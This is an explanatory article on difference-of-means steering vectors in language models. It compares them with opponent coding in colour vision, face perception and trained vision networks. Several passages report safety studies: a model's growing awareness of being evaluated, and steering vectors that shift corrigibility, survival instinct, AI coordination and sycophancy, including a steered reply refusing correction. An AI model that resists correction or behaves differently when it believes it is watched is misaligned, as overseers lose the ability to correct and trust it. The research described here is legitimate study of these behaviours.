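# Opposed concepts in neural networks and the reliability of difference-based steering vectors

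## Activations, directions and the difference of means

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a neural network's internal activity while it runs, to change its behaviour without retraining it. To make one, researchers usually run the network on examples that show a concept, such as honesty or positive sentiment, and on contrasting examples that show its opposite or lack it. They average the internal activity over each set and subtract the second average from the first. The same vector can also be used to detect the concept, because activity that lies further along the vector should contain more of the concept.

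The method takes little compute, and AI companies have used it to test their own products. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that Anthropic researchers examining Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025 found that the model had become more aware of being under evaluation. They steered it to mention this less often, partly using contrasts between prompts that announced a real scenario and prompts that announced a fictional one. How much such an experiment can show depends on whether the subtraction found the intended concept or something that varied with it.

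### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. At each token's position, every layer then computes another list of numbers and adds it to the sum of the embedding and all previous layers' outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by taking weighted sums of its numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

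An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position while it processes an input. In work on steering, it is usually the state of the residual stream. The list has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A researcher can therefore add a vector by hand, and the later layers will process it along with everything else. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. The individual entries therefore have no special role. This is a reason to look for concepts in directions, which involve many entries, rather than in single entries.

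### Directions and the subtraction that finds them

A direction is a vector in activation space, ignoring its length. If a concept is a direction, activations shift along the same line whenever the concept is present, whatever else the text is about, and they shift further when there is more of it.

The idea predates the transformer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in word embeddings "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector to the embeddings of many masculine words gives approximately those of their feminine counterparts. However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one such test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

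The difference of means looks for such a direction with two sets of examples. Write $D_+$ for the examples that show the concept, $D_-$ for the comparison set, and $a(x)$ for the activation on input $x$ at a chosen layer and position. The vector is then

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} a(x).$$

The examples often come as contrast pairs, two inputs meant to differ only in the concept of interest. In that case $v$ is also the average of the differences within the pairs. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) describes a common substitute for cases without matched opposites, which is to subtract the average over the whole dataset. The paper applies this method to models that write out long chains of reasoning and obtains a vector for backtracking, which means abandoning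 one approach for another. Adding the vector increased backtracking and subtracting it reduced it, although no example in the comparison set had to show an "opposite" of backtracking.

For example, if activations had only three numbers and averaged (3, 1, 2) on the first set and (1, 1, 0) on the second, the difference would be $v$ = (2, 0, 2). The middle entry is zero because the two averages are equal there.

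We can detect the concept in a new activation by taking its dot product with $v$, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. The dot product measures how far the activation extends along $v$, up to a constant factor. For the activation (3, 5, 1) it is 6 + 0 + 2 = 8. The two averages score 10 and 2, so a threshold halfway between them, at 6, classifies the new activation as containing the concept. This rule is a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from activations. Researchers also build probes by fitting the weights to labelled examples instead of subtracting averages.

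Steering replaces each activation $a$ with

$$a' = a + \alpha v,$$

where the multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the activation (3, 5, 1) becomes (4, 5, 2). The formula takes no account of how much of the behaviour the activation already contains, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies. The same multiplier can therefore leave a model with different amounts of the behaviour in different contexts.

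### From one pair to hundreds

Researchers had already used vector arithmetic to steer image generators, for example by shifting activations along one direction to produce smiling faces. In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors for a language model, but each vector required a separate run of numerical optimisation. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, replaced the optimisation with a single subtraction, which they named activation addition. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it continued other text. Without the vector, the model completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you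 forever."

The second prompt did not have to be the opposite of the first. To make a vector for weddings, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activation on a blank prompt from the activation on the word "weddings". Adding this vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of outputs that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

Two months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named the wider programme of reading concepts from a network's activations and controlling its behaviour through them. They mostly collected differences between paired activations and applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. They also erased concepts by subtracting from each activation the part that lay along the vector. They argued that a direction that predicts a concept is evidence only of a correlation,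 and that a causal claim requires an experiment that stimulates or suppresses that direction.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), often cited as Rimsky et al., went back to plain averages and took them over hundreds of contrast pairs to reduce the noise of a single pair. Its method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), became a standard method in a field that grew quickly. A survey by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, drew on more than 130 papers.

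Newer methods can steer better. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports one that outperformed every other activation-based method in all 12 settings tested, and improved on the difference of means by 75% to 151% on AxBench, a steering benchmark. Researchers still use the difference of means, however. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (November 2026) uses it because it is simpler and well supported.

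### One question, two letters

One behaviour Panickssery and colleagues studied was corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or modification by humans. In one question from their dataset, they tell the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and less formal language, and ask whether it consents, with answer A for yes and answer B for no.

To make a contrast pair, they wrote out the question and its two options twice, with the copies identical except that one ended with the letter A and the other with the letter B. They ran Llama 2 7B Chat, a chat model from Meta, on both copies, recorded the activation at the letter's position, and subtracted the B activation from the A activation. When the model continued writing after the letter, it typically justified the answer it appeared to have given, so even a single letter was enough to commit the text to one of the options.

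They averaged these differences over 290 corrigibility questions and rescaled the result so that the vectors for different behaviours had the same length. They then gave the model new questions and added the vector, times a multiplier, at every position after the user's prompt. The effects were largest at layer 13 and nearby layers. The table shows the average probability that the 7B model gave to the answer matching each behaviour, over 50 questions not used to make the vector.

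| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Hallucination (accepting or inventing falsehoods) | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
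| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

The effect on corrigibility also appeared in free text. The researchers asked the model to authorise a change to a more formal tone. It agreed when they added twice the vector, but when they subtracted the same amount, its reply began "I'm afraid I cannot comply with such a request."

In other rows, adding and subtracting the vector did not have opposite effects. The sycophancy score fell both when the sycophancy vector was added and when it was subtracted. Subtracting the myopia vector reduced myopic behaviour, but adding it did not increase it. A vector's label can also be misleading. In the free-text example for survival instinct, adding the vector produced an answer that accepted being unplugged, and subtracting it produced a refusal. GPT-4, which graded the free-text answers, was instructed to give high marks for comfort with deactivation, so a higher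 grade meant less survival instinct.

Panickssery and colleagues found that the vectors could also detect behaviours. In a refusal to help hack an Instagram account, the activations for the words "I cannot help" had a positive component along the refusal vector, while those for the words describing the hack had a negative one.

### Sparse autoencoders and the linear representation hypothesis

Subtraction requires someone to choose a concept and supply examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs neither, since it learns from unlabelled activations. It rewrites an activation as a sum,

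$$a \approx b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are learned directions called latents, and the $z_i$ are their strengths on the input at hand. The list of latents is much longer than the activation, but only a few have a strength above zero on any one input. Training adjusts the directions so that these few reproduce the activation closely. The long list reflects a belief that networks pack in more concepts than their activations have entries. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that this is possible: the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover each one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models. The strengths are usually non-negative, because, as *Thinking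 vs. NoThinking* (2026) explains, the encoder typically sets negative values to zero. A latent for positive sentiment can therefore be absent or present to some degree, but it cannot run below zero to stand for negative sentiment.

Both tools draw on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent each concept as a direction, represent its strength as length along that direction, and combine concepts by addition. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, that all features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version faces counterexamples, such as language models that represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is hard to refute, because a failure for one concept or model leaves open whether it holds for others. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis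 Needs a Group Action*, point out that a difference vector and a probe are different mathematical objects, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. The difference vector is a movement from one activation to another, and the probe is a rule for turning an activation into a score. If the activation coordinates are stretched, the difference vector stretches with them, but the probe's weights must shrink correspondingly to give the same scores. Showing that a concept can be detected therefore does not establish that it can be steered.

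### What a subtraction leaves open

Any two sets of examples with different averages yield a difference vector, and changing the sign of any vector reverses it, so the result always looks like a scale with two ends. This seems natural for love and hate, but less so for weddings and a blank prompt, or for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has a well-known latent in Claude 3 Sonnet and no evident opposite. Brains store some quantities as a balance between two signals that favour opposite ends of one scale, which is called opponent coding. Do language models also hold concepts as opposed pairs, or does the opposition come only from the subtraction?

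The examples may also differ in ways other than the concept, and any such difference is a confound. In CAA the two prompts of a pair end in different letters, and Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separated by letter, while separation by behaviour emerged only about a third of the way through the layers. Hand-written contrasts are prone to confounds, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) cites earlier warnings that they can capture shortcuts instead of the mechanism of interest. Some researchers screen their pairs. To build a vector for altruism, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) had another model rate each response for the trait from 0 to 100, and kept only pairs in which the positive response scored at least 50 and the negative one scored below 50. This filter checks that the intended trait differs within each pair, but not that everything else stays the same.

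## Opponent coding in brains and vision networks

The idea of opponent coding comes from nineteenth-century research on colour, and neuroscientists have since applied it to faces and other things we see. Their work includes well-studied examples of opposed pairs and several experiments that suggested an opposition the brain may not contain.

### Colour vision since Hering

In the late nineteenth century, Ewald Hering noted that no colour looks both red and green, or both blue and yellow, although orange looks both red and yellow. He concluded that red and green are opposite ends of one scale, and blue and yellow are opposite ends of another. His rival Hermann von Helmholtz held that colour vision depends on three receptors, each sensitive to a different range of wavelengths. Later discoveries supported parts of both theories, as *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural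 scenes* (Belsten, Frady and Olshausen, 2026) recounts. The retina has three types of colour receptor, called cones, and neurons further along compute differences between the cones' signals.

*How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) defines an opponent neuron as one that is excited by some stimulus and inhibited by another of the same type. Researchers first observed such neurons around 1960. In 1966 Russell De Valois and colleagues reported them in a monkey's lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex. Red light excited some of the cells and green light inhibited them, while others responded in opposite ways to blue and yellow. This seemed to confirm Hering's theory, but in 1984 Andrew Derrington and colleagues found that the cells' axes follow differences between cones and do not line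 up with Hering's four hues. The brain does represent colours as opposed signals, but the ends of the scale these cells use are not what we call "red" and "green".

After someone stares at a red patch, a white wall looks greenish because the cones that respond most to the patch have lost sensitivity, so the wall excites the other cones relatively more. This happens before any neuron compares the cones, and would happen even if none did. *Visual adaptation and face perception* (Webster and MacLeod, 2011) calls it a common mistake to cite such afterimages as further evidence for Hering's theory. To establish opponency, researchers had to show that signals from different cones work against each other.

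### Two channels for one signal

Let $s$ be a colour's distance from neutral grey on a red–green scale, with positive values for red and negative values for green. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so a neuron that is silent at grey can represent only one side of the scale. Two neurons can divide the work:

$$r_+ = \max(s, 0), \qquad r_- = \max(-s, 0), \qquad s = r_+ - r_-.$$

If $s = -3$, the first channel is silent and the second fires at 3, so subtracting the second from the first gives −3. Both channels are silent at grey. Webster and MacLeod call this a split-range code.

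In a second version of the two-channel model, both channels respond across the whole scale, one rising as the other falls. We can write $r_+ = c + s/2$ and $r_- = c - s/2$, where the constant $c$ is large enough to keep both rates positive. The difference is again $s$, but at the neutral point both channels now fire at the same rate, $c$, instead of being silent. Research on faces mostly uses this version. A single neuron can also cover both sides if it fires steadily at the neutral point and its rate can rise or fall from there.

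The entries of a transformer's residual stream can be negative, so a language model does not need two channels to represent both signs. Most sparse autoencoders need two because their latents cannot have negative strengths.

### When a pair is more efficient

Webster and MacLeod report that the split-range code improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 41%, over two channels that each cover the full scale. Suppose that $s$ runs from −1 to 1 and that each channel fires at rates from 0 to $R$, with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A full-scale channel changes its rate by $R/2$ per unit of $s$, so it estimates $s$ with an error of $2\sigma/R$. Averaging two such channels reduces the error to $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/R$. A split-range channel covers half the scale and changes its rate by $R$ per unit, so its error is $\sigma/R$ if the silent channel adds no noise.

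Taking differences also makes small variations easier to amplify. In natural scenes, the balance between the responses of red- and green-sensitive cones has a standard deviation of only a few per cent, while light intensity varies by a factor of two or three. A channel that carries only the difference between the responses can amplify it without amplifying the much larger changes in intensity.

These advantages do not apply to every quantity. The retina has ON cells, which respond to increases in light, and OFF cells, which respond to decreases, but the brain does not split every variable in this way. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, worked out when it should. They considered a set of neurons with firing rates $z(I)$ that encode one variable $I$. Another part of the brain recovers $I$ by taking a weighted sum of the rates and adding a constant $b$. The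 best code minimises the cost of firing plus the cost of the weights:

$$\min \;\langle \lVert z(I)\rVert^2\rangle + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{T} z(I) + b = I, \quad z(I) \ge 0,$$

where angle brackets denote an average over the values that $I$ takes.

Dorrell and colleagues solve this with general conditions for constrained optimisation, but a small adjustment to a one-channel code gives the same threshold. If a channel contributes $f = wz$ to the sum, its cost is $\langle f^2\rangle/w^2 + \lambda w^2$. With the best choice of $w$ this equals $2\sqrt{\lambda}\sqrt{\langle f^2\rangle}$, so the cost is proportional to the typical size of the contribution. Suppose $I$ is never negative and a single ON channel supplies all of it. Now raise the constant $b$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The ON channel can supply $\varepsilon$ less, which saves about $\varepsilon\langle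 I\rangle/\sqrt{\langle I^2\rangle}$ in the same units. But whenever $I$ is zero the total is now too high by $\varepsilon$, and an OFF channel has to subtract the excess, at a cost of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathrm{Prob}(I=0)}$. The OFF channel is not worth adding if this cost exceeds the saving, which happens when

$$\mathrm{Prob}(I=0) > \frac{\langle I\rangle^2}{\langle I^2\rangle}.$$

For example, if $I$ is sometimes zero and otherwise equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, a single channel is best once $I$ is zero more than three sevenths of the time. Dorrell and colleagues matched this threshold in simulations. They use it to explain why the retina splits each signal into a pair of channels, while the cortex often does not: signals are rarely zero in the retina, but many are usually zero in the cortex. If similar reasoning applies to a language model, a concept such as the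 Golden Gate Bridge, which most text never mentions, should have a one-sided representation.

A list of one-sided features can still contain opposed pairs, because some of the features may exclude each other. Belsten and colleagues applied sparse coding, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to the colours of more than 225 million pixels from 503 photographs of natural scenes. Their model represented each colour as a sum of a few directions with non-negative strengths. With six directions, the model learned three pairs (red and green, blue and yellow, black and white), and the members of each pair suppressed each other so that they were not active together. With only four directions, it learned red, yellow-green, a bluish black and a bluish white.

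### Faces and anti-faces

Faces are a more contested case. Psychologists often describe a face as a point in a space with many dimensions, such as the width of the jaw or the height of the eyes, with the average face $m$ at the centre. From any individual face $x$ they can make a series of others,

$$x_\alpha = m + \alpha(x - m).$$

This is the same operation as steering, where the vector is the difference between one face and the average face. *Psychophysical evidence for a non-linear representation of facial identity* explains that values of $\alpha$ above 1 give caricatures, which people recognise faster and more accurately than the original. Negative values give anti-faces, which differ from the average in the opposite direction from the original.

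Ross and Palmeri (2016), in *The Importance of Formalizing Computational Models of Face Adaptation Aftereffects*, describe a classic experiment with anti-faces by David Leopold and colleagues. Participants learned to name four faces: Adam, Jim, John and Henry. When shown the average face, they were equally likely to give it any of the four names. But after looking at "anti-Adam" for a few seconds, they more often called the average face Adam. A follow-up experiment found that this shift was larger along lines that passed through the average face than along other lines, which suggested that the brain encodes faces by how they differ from the average, a scheme psychologists call norm-based coding.

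The two-channel model, in which one group of neurons responds most to wide jaws and another to narrow ones, explains the effect easily. Looking at a narrow jaw weakens the second group more, so the balance shifts and an average jaw looks wide. The rival model has many channels, each responding to a narrow part of the scale. Looking at a face then weakens only the channels that respond to similar faces, so faces on either side of it look less like it.

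If the brain codes faces with many narrow channels, looking at a very extreme face should have little effect on how the average face looks, because few channels respond to both. In the first experiment of *Beyond opponent coding of facial identity* (2018), the effect rose steeply as the adapting faces became more extreme, then levelled off without falling. This result ruled out the model with many narrow channels and fitted the one with two broad channels.

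The second experiment tested for a third channel that responds most to the average face. Viewing two opposite extremes alternately should weaken the outer channels and leave the middle one relatively strong, so participants should accept a wider range of faces as average. Viewing the average face should weaken the middle channel and narrow that range. Both changes occurred, and the three-channel model gave the best fit to the two experiments combined. But a two-channel model also fitted very well if participants could change their standard for calling a face average.

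Ross and Palmeri raise a more basic objection, that researchers mostly derived the models' predictions from sketches in one or two dimensions. Ross and Palmeri built working versions of the models and simulated the earlier experiments. A model that stored only individual faces, with no average and no opposed channels, reproduced both Leopold's result and the follow-up, because the stored faces cluster around the average and because narrow channels behave differently in many dimensions than intuition suggests. One of the two norm-based models they tested failed to reproduce the follow-up. Emery and Webster, in *Inferring the neural representation of faces from adaptation aftereffects*, add that the difference between the rival theories can depend less on the number of channels than on how the brain combines their outputs.

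Researchers also disagree about particular attributes. Zhao, Seriès and colleagues found in 2011 that aftereffects for gender rose and then fell as the adapting faces became more extreme, which would be expected if many narrow channels coded gender. Pond, Kloth and colleagues defend the two-channel account in *Aftereffects support opponent coding of face gender*. For age, Storrs (2015), in *Facial Age Aftereffects Provide Some Evidence for Local Repulsion*, reanalysed data that another team had interpreted as evidence for norm-based coding. She found that a model in which faces look less like the adapting age fitted the data at least as well. The original team defended its conclusion in *Model Fitting Versus Curve Fitting*.

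Facial expressions show most clearly that a mathematical opposite need not be meaningful. Webster and MacLeod constructed the opposites of six basic expressions (joy, anger, sadness, surprise, fear and disgust). The originals were mostly easy to identify, but the opposites were ambiguous. For example, the opposite of a happy face did not clearly look sad or angry. Some expressions have no natural opposite. The mouth is open in a surprised face, but it is already closed in a neutral face and can't close further. Webster and MacLeod suggest that people may perceive expressions along six one-sided dimensions that start from a neutral face.

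### Neurons with an exciting and a suppressing feature

Aftereffects provide only indirect evidence about neurons. Franke, Karantzas and colleagues examined single neurons directly in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (eLife, 2025). A traditional view treats a visual neuron as a detector that fires when its preferred pattern appears and otherwise stays nearly silent. They asked whether the images that produce the weakest responses also have something in common.

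The recordings covered 453 neurons in macaque V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, and 394 in V4, which responds to more complex shapes, textures and colours. Each area's data came from two monkeys, which kept their eyes on a fixed point while natural images appeared for 120 milliseconds each. Each session used 7,500 to 15,000 different images.

A monkey cannot view a million images, so the team trained "digital twins", models that predict how each recorded neuron would respond to any image. Each twin predicts one neuron's firing from visual features extracted by an artificial network trained to recognise objects. The team tested the twins on images not used in their training and kept the neurons whose predicted and recorded responses had a correlation above 0.4. This left 443 neurons in V1 (98%) and 205 in V4 (52%).

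To find each neuron's preferred and suppressing images, they ran about 1.2 million photographs through the twins and ranked them by predicted response. They also started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise or lower the predicted response as far as possible. They set all images to the same overall contrast so that dim or faint images would not rank last for that reason alone.

Some neurons responded strongly to only a few images, like traditional detectors. Others responded in a graded way to most images. These tended to fire more than the first group when the screen was blank, which left room for their firing to fall. The two groups had no sharp boundary, but the team's cutoff put 315 of the V1 neurons (71%) and 168 of the V4 neurons (82%) in the graded group.

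For most graded neurons, the images at each extreme had consistent content. The team measured similarity with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of which images look alike. In V1, the most activating images resembled one another significantly more than they resembled random images for 293 of the 315 neurons, and the least activating images did so for 281, so at least 259 neurons passed both tests. In V4, all 168 neurons passed both.

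Because these extremes came from models, the team checked them against the recordings. Among the test images the monkeys had seen, the one with the lowest predicted response usually reduced a graded neuron's firing below its blank-screen level. For the detector-like neurons, the twins predicted the strongest response but not the weakest. The same images were also extreme for separately trained models. The team found the same pattern in recordings from three visual areas in eight mice.

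The suppressing feature was usually not the opposite of the preferred one. In the team's illustration, concave curves excite a neuron and a texture of green dots suppresses it. The team saw no consistent relationship between the two features across neurons, but has not yet measured this precisely. Franke and Karantzas describe the two ends as "often qualitatively different rather than simple inverses". They contrast this with DINO, an artificial vision network in which other researchers found axes with opposite meanings at their two ends. An axis can therefore have a consistent meaning at each end without running from a concept to its opposite. Reducing the activity of the neuron in the illustration would move it towards green dots, not towards convex curves.

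Both features helped explain how the graded neurons responded to other images. In V4, an image's similarity to the most and least activating images accounted for 23% of the variation in these neurons' predicted responses, compared with 4% for random images. Replacing only the least activating image made the predictions worse for graded neurons but hardly affected them for detector-like ones. The team also found that features that excited one neuron often suppressed others, including neurons in a different monkey.

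One of eLife's two reviewers called the work a "tour de force" and found it comprehensive and convincing, but asked why the results pointed to a few shared dimensions rather than many of varying strength. The other praised the comparison of species but noted that the twins predicted V4 much less well than V1, and asked whether they would do even worse in areas that recognise objects. The same reviewer said it was still unclear what the inhibitory axes are and how they arise. The researchers promised clarifications but left the question about the axes to future work.

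### Colour-opponent cells in trained networks

Artificial networks can develop opponent cells without anyone designing them. Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied convolutional neural networks, which process images by applying the same small filters at every position. They showed that a bottleneck, a layer with few channels through which all the information must pass, can make these networks develop filters like those in the retina, which respond in opposite ways to light at their centre and light around it. Harris and colleagues later studied whether a bottleneck also affects how such networks represent colour.

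The researchers trained 2,490 networks in nine settings, varying the depth of the networks and the width of the bottleneck. They tested the artificial cells much as physiologists test real ones, by showing them different colours and striped patterns and recording their responses. They counted a cell as opponent only if some stimuli raised its activity above a baseline and others lowered it below that baseline. Earlier research had found cells excited by two roughly opposite hues, but a cell like this is not opponent unless other stimuli inhibit it.

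In networks with a bottleneck in the second layer, almost all cells in that layer became opponent for both colour and position, while cells in the next layer became non-opponent. Networks without a bottleneck did not organise this way. Deeper networks with tight bottlenecks learned a simple code based on differences between colour channels, while shallower networks without bottlenecks learned a more complex, non-linear code.

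A plausible reason is that the colour channels of an image carry much the same information, since a bright surface raises all of them. A narrow layer can avoid this repetition by representing overall brightness once and using its other channels for differences between colours. When Belsten and colleagues looked for uncorrelated combinations of the three cone signals in natural scenes, they found one sum and two differences, and the sum varied more than ten times as much as either difference. In these networks, opponency depended on the architecture and could be present in one layer and absent from the next, so finding an opposed pair at one layer does not show that the whole network uses it.

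### Opponent curves without opponent coding

Harris and colleagues looked inside their networks, but researchers studying human observers often have only behaviour to work from. In the 1950s Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich measured opponent colours with an experiment called hue cancellation. An observer sees light of a single wavelength and adds light of another colour until a hue disappears, for example adding green until the light no longer looks reddish. The amount of green needed measures how red the original light looked. Repeating this across the spectrum gives one curve that runs from red to green and another from yellow to blue. Textbooks present these curves as the first measurements of the opponent mechanisms that Hering had proposed.

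Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments*, repeated the experiment with artificial observers. For each wavelength $\lambda$, a computer searched for the amounts $w_c$ of four cancelling lights $E_c$ that made the mixture match a grey reference $W$ as closely as possible:

$$w^\star(\lambda) = \arg\min_{w}\; \left| R'(W) - R'\Big(E_\lambda \oplus \sum_c w_c E_c\Big)\right|.$$

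Here $R'$ is the observer's internal representation of a colour, and $\oplus$ means shining lights together. Light can't be added in negative amounts, so a negative weight means adding that light to the grey reference instead.

The observers were identity networks, whose output equals their input, so they did no processing that could create opponent colours. One represented colours as the red, green and blue values of a digital image, one as the responses of the three human cones, and one in an opponent code. All three produced curves much like the human ones. The first two contained no opposed signals, so we cannot tell from the curves whether an observer uses an opponent code.

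The curves depended instead on which lights the experimenters chose. They resembled human curves most closely with the wavelengths used in the original experiment (475, 500, 580 and 700 nanometres), and less closely as the lights moved away from these values. Vila-Tomás and colleagues explain this as a change of coordinates. If the cancelling lights form complementary pairs, each pair defines an axis, and the experiment measures every colour along the axes the experimenters chose.

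This does not refute opponent coding in humans, since recordings from individual cells support it independently. But the same caution applies to a difference of means, because the researcher's two sets of examples define its axis.

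## The view that language models store concepts as opposites

If a model stores a concept as a contrast between two alternatives, subtracting one set of examples from another recovers the concept as the model stores it. Some researchers base this view on the meanings of words, and others on structures they have found inside networks.

### Concepts as counterfactual word pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized the idea in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as any factor that can change in isolation, such as the language of a text or the gender of the person it describes. Each concept has two values, and they specify it with counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that value. For the concept male⇒female, the pairs include ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"). The arrow fixes the order of the values,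 so changing the concept to female⇒male reverses the sign of its vector.

Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and English⇒French are separable, because the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable.

The theory describes the last step of a language model, which turns a text $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$ and compares it with a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word $y$:

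$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^{T}\gamma(y)\big).$$

When we compare the chances of two words, the normalising constant cancels, and the logarithm of the odds is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^{T}\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

A concept has a linear representation, in this sense, if the differences for all its pairs are positive multiples of one vector $\bar\gamma_W$. That vector then works as a probe for every pair. Park and colleagues consider it better than a probe fitted to examples. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a fitted probe for French could also learn to detect men, but the differences within counterfactual pairs would not contain this correlation.

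Steering requires a second vector, $\bar\lambda_W$, in the space of texts. It comes from pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", which change the odds of the target concept but not of any separable concept. Park and colleagues prove that $\bar\lambda_W^{T}\bar\gamma_W > 0$ and that $\bar\lambda_W^{T}\bar\gamma_Z = 0$ for every separable concept $Z$. Adding $c\,\bar\lambda_W$ to the text's vector therefore raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" in proportion to $c$, but does not change the odds of "roi" over "king". If "queen" and "king" start out equally likely and the added vector raises the log odds by 2, "queen" gets 88% of their combined probability. In this theory, subtracting the vector shifts the log odds by exactly the same amount in the opposite direction, so "queen" would get 12%.

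Context pairs that change only one concept are hard to find, so Park and colleagues derive steering vectors from word vectors. This takes some care, because training determines only the probabilities of words. Stretching all the word vectors along one direction, and shrinking the text vectors along it to match, would leave every probability unchanged but would alter the angles between concepts. They therefore choose a new measure of angle, the causal inner product, under which separable concepts are perpendicular. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary, which gives the conversion

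$$\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_W.$$

They acknowledge that other measures would also satisfy their conditions and that they have no principle for choosing among them.

In tests on Llama 2 7B, the team found shared directions for gender, translation, plurals and the relation between countries and capitals. Lee and colleagues note that the relation between a whole and its parts is an exception. They also consider the right angles between separable concepts weak evidence, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The proofs cover only the last layer, but CAA had its largest effects on Llama 2 7B at about layer 13 of 32.

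A more basic problem is that the definition assumes a concept has only two values, a restriction Park and colleagues say they adopt to keep the exposition simple. English and French are alternatives but not opposites, as a third language shows. If English⇒French and English⇒Russian are different directions, then subtracting the first from French leads to English, but subtracting it again leads to no particular language.

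Other concepts lack suitable word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example, and adds that one pair of words can correspond to several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender and in their rank in a pack of cards. The original team later addressed part of this problem. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) point out that many natural concepts, such as whether a text is about an animal, have no natural contrast, and they extend the theory to represent such concepts.

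### Concepts as repeated differences

Counterfactual pairs require a researcher to name the concept first. Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, look for differences that recur without anyone choosing them. The title refers to the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who held that concepts arise from difference and repetition and are not universal essences. Their algorithm has four steps:

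1. Pair the activations at random, so that each one appears once on each side of a subtraction, and compute the differences.
2. Project all the activations onto each difference and measure the skewness of the results, which is positive when most values are near zero and a few are very large. Where the skewness is negative, reverse the sign of the difference.
3. Group the differences with k-means, a method that assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Highly skewed differences get less weight, because they would otherwise fill the list with near-duplicates.
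4. Use the centre of each group as a concept vector.

The second step makes a direction and its reverse count as one concept. The method is also closely related to the difference of means. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical technique for separating two labelled groups, uses the direction $(\Sigma_A + \Sigma_B)^{-1}(\mu_A - \mu_B)$, where $\mu$ is a group's average and $\Sigma$ describes its spread. If both groups spread equally in every direction, this reduces to the difference between the averages. Cornet and colleagues make that assumption and treat the two activations in each random pair as the averages of two groups.

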